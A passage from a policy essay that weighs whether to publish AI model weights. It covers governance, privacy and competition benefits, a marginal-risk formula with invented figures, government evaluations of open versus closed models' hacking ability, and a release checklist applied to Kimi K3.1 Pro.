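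In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, because the government did not want private companies' policies to determine how it could use AI for national security. Grogan concludes that open weights are the most governable kind of AI for a state, since no vendor can withdraw them. This is true of the state's own copy, but it also means the state can't withdraw copies that others hold.

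Privacy is another benefit. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to a developer. Solaiman and colleagues add that local users can adapt the model without restriction. Researchers, including AISI's own Model Transparency team, also need weights because some safety research requires looking inside a model. Public weights also let hosts compete to serve the same model, so a customer can leave an expensive host without learning how a new model behaves.

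A developer could provide several of these benefits without publishing the weights, by licensing them privately to hospitals, ministries and research groups and letting several hosts compete. But the developer would choose who got them, and might refuse customers in poorer countries or its own critics. Only publication ensures that no company or government can cut everyone off. That protection matters most to people who can't rely on either their own government or a foreign supplier.

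Gomes also argues that restrictions can move AI use to places with less oversight. The supporting evidence includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using banned AI tools. People do evade rules about chips and apps, but a decision not to publish weights is much harder to evade, since nobody can run weights they have never had. People are more likely to turn to another open-weight model, so the benefit of withholding one depends on how good the others are.

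### The marginal-risk test

The marginal-risk test asks how much harm a release adds to what would have happened without it. For an attack that people might attempt with a model's help, a simple version is

added harm = attempts × (chance of success with the release − chance without it) × damage per success

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month, the release raises their chance of success from 5% to 8%, and each success does $100,000 of damage. The release then adds $3 million of harm a month. If another developer would have published an equally capable model four months later, the release adds about $12 million in total. An assessor should subtract any harm that defenders prevent by using the same model, such as finding flaws in software that nobody has checked for years.

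Those figures are invented, and they leave out people who attack only because the release makes it cheap. Another 500 attempts a month at an 8% success rate would add $4 million, more than the release added by helping existing attackers. This kind of effect may matter more at present. The NCSC found that the new attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel.

The right baseline for judging a release is what attackers could really get without it, which includes older open models, closed models with their safeguards on, and resold access. AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, but it tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. The comparison therefore doesn't show that attackers gained nothing in November that they hadn't had since June.

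In July, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December, it found that the gap had broadly held. Barry reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap gives defenders time to prepare, but the models that reach the public keep getting better at hacking.

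AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, broke into Zero Energy in every completed run. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, an open-weight model will be able to break into it in the first half of 2027.

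None of this measures the harm open weights have added so far. K3.1 Pro can't explain most of the rise in attacks that the NCSC saw, because the rise began in September and Moonshot published the weights in November. Cheaper models were evidently good enough for the attackers. Some attackers used resold access, so attacks would have continued without open weights, though probably in smaller numbers. The NCSC also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, which suggests the added risk falls mostly on organisations with weak defences. AISI warns against applying its results to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

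The test is weaker when developers release models in quick succession. Each model may add little to the one before, but ten releases that each raise attackers' success by three points raise it by thirty in total. An assessor should therefore compare a new model with the best ones available now and with those of a year earlier. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro scored about 5 points below an existing open-weight model and 48 points above K3, which Moonshot had released three months before.

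### A checklist for a release decision

The table compares two models on the same questions. The smaller one is a hypothetical general assistant with 8 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop.

| Question | Small assistant | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| What could it do without safeguards, and with more training and inference? | Probably nothing dangerous, but the developer must test this | Attack networks about as well as the best closed models of June 2026, or better |
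| Who could run it? | Almost anyone | Anyone who can rent a large server or pay a host |
| What does it add to what attackers already have? | Little, if similar models are free | Better network attacks than any earlier open model |
| Who could limit it after release? | Libraries and app stores, briefly | Large hosts, for most ordinary users |
| Who benefits from public weights? | People with private data, poor connections or little money | Companies, governments, researchers and customers of competing hosts |
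| Would a narrower release do? | No, there are too many users to approve one by one | For many of them, through private licences |
| Have outsiders tested the final version? | They can do so cheaply | AISI published its results five weeks after the weights came out |

The developer of the small assistant should publish its weights if the tests find nothing worrying, because most of the assistant's value comes from being available to everyone and the added risk is low. But almost nobody could limit it after release, so the tests have to include versions that skilled outsiders have tried to make more dangerous. The developer can afford these tests because the model is cheap to run and retrain.

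Moonshot should have waited before publishing K3.1 Pro's weights. It was already serving the model through its own apps and API, so most customers would have lost little from a delay of two or three months. In that time, AISI could have finished its tests, and Moonshot could have given the weights to security teams and researchers first. A rival might have published something equally capable in the meantime, but even a gain of only those few months would have been substantial compared with the four to seven months that defenders now have.
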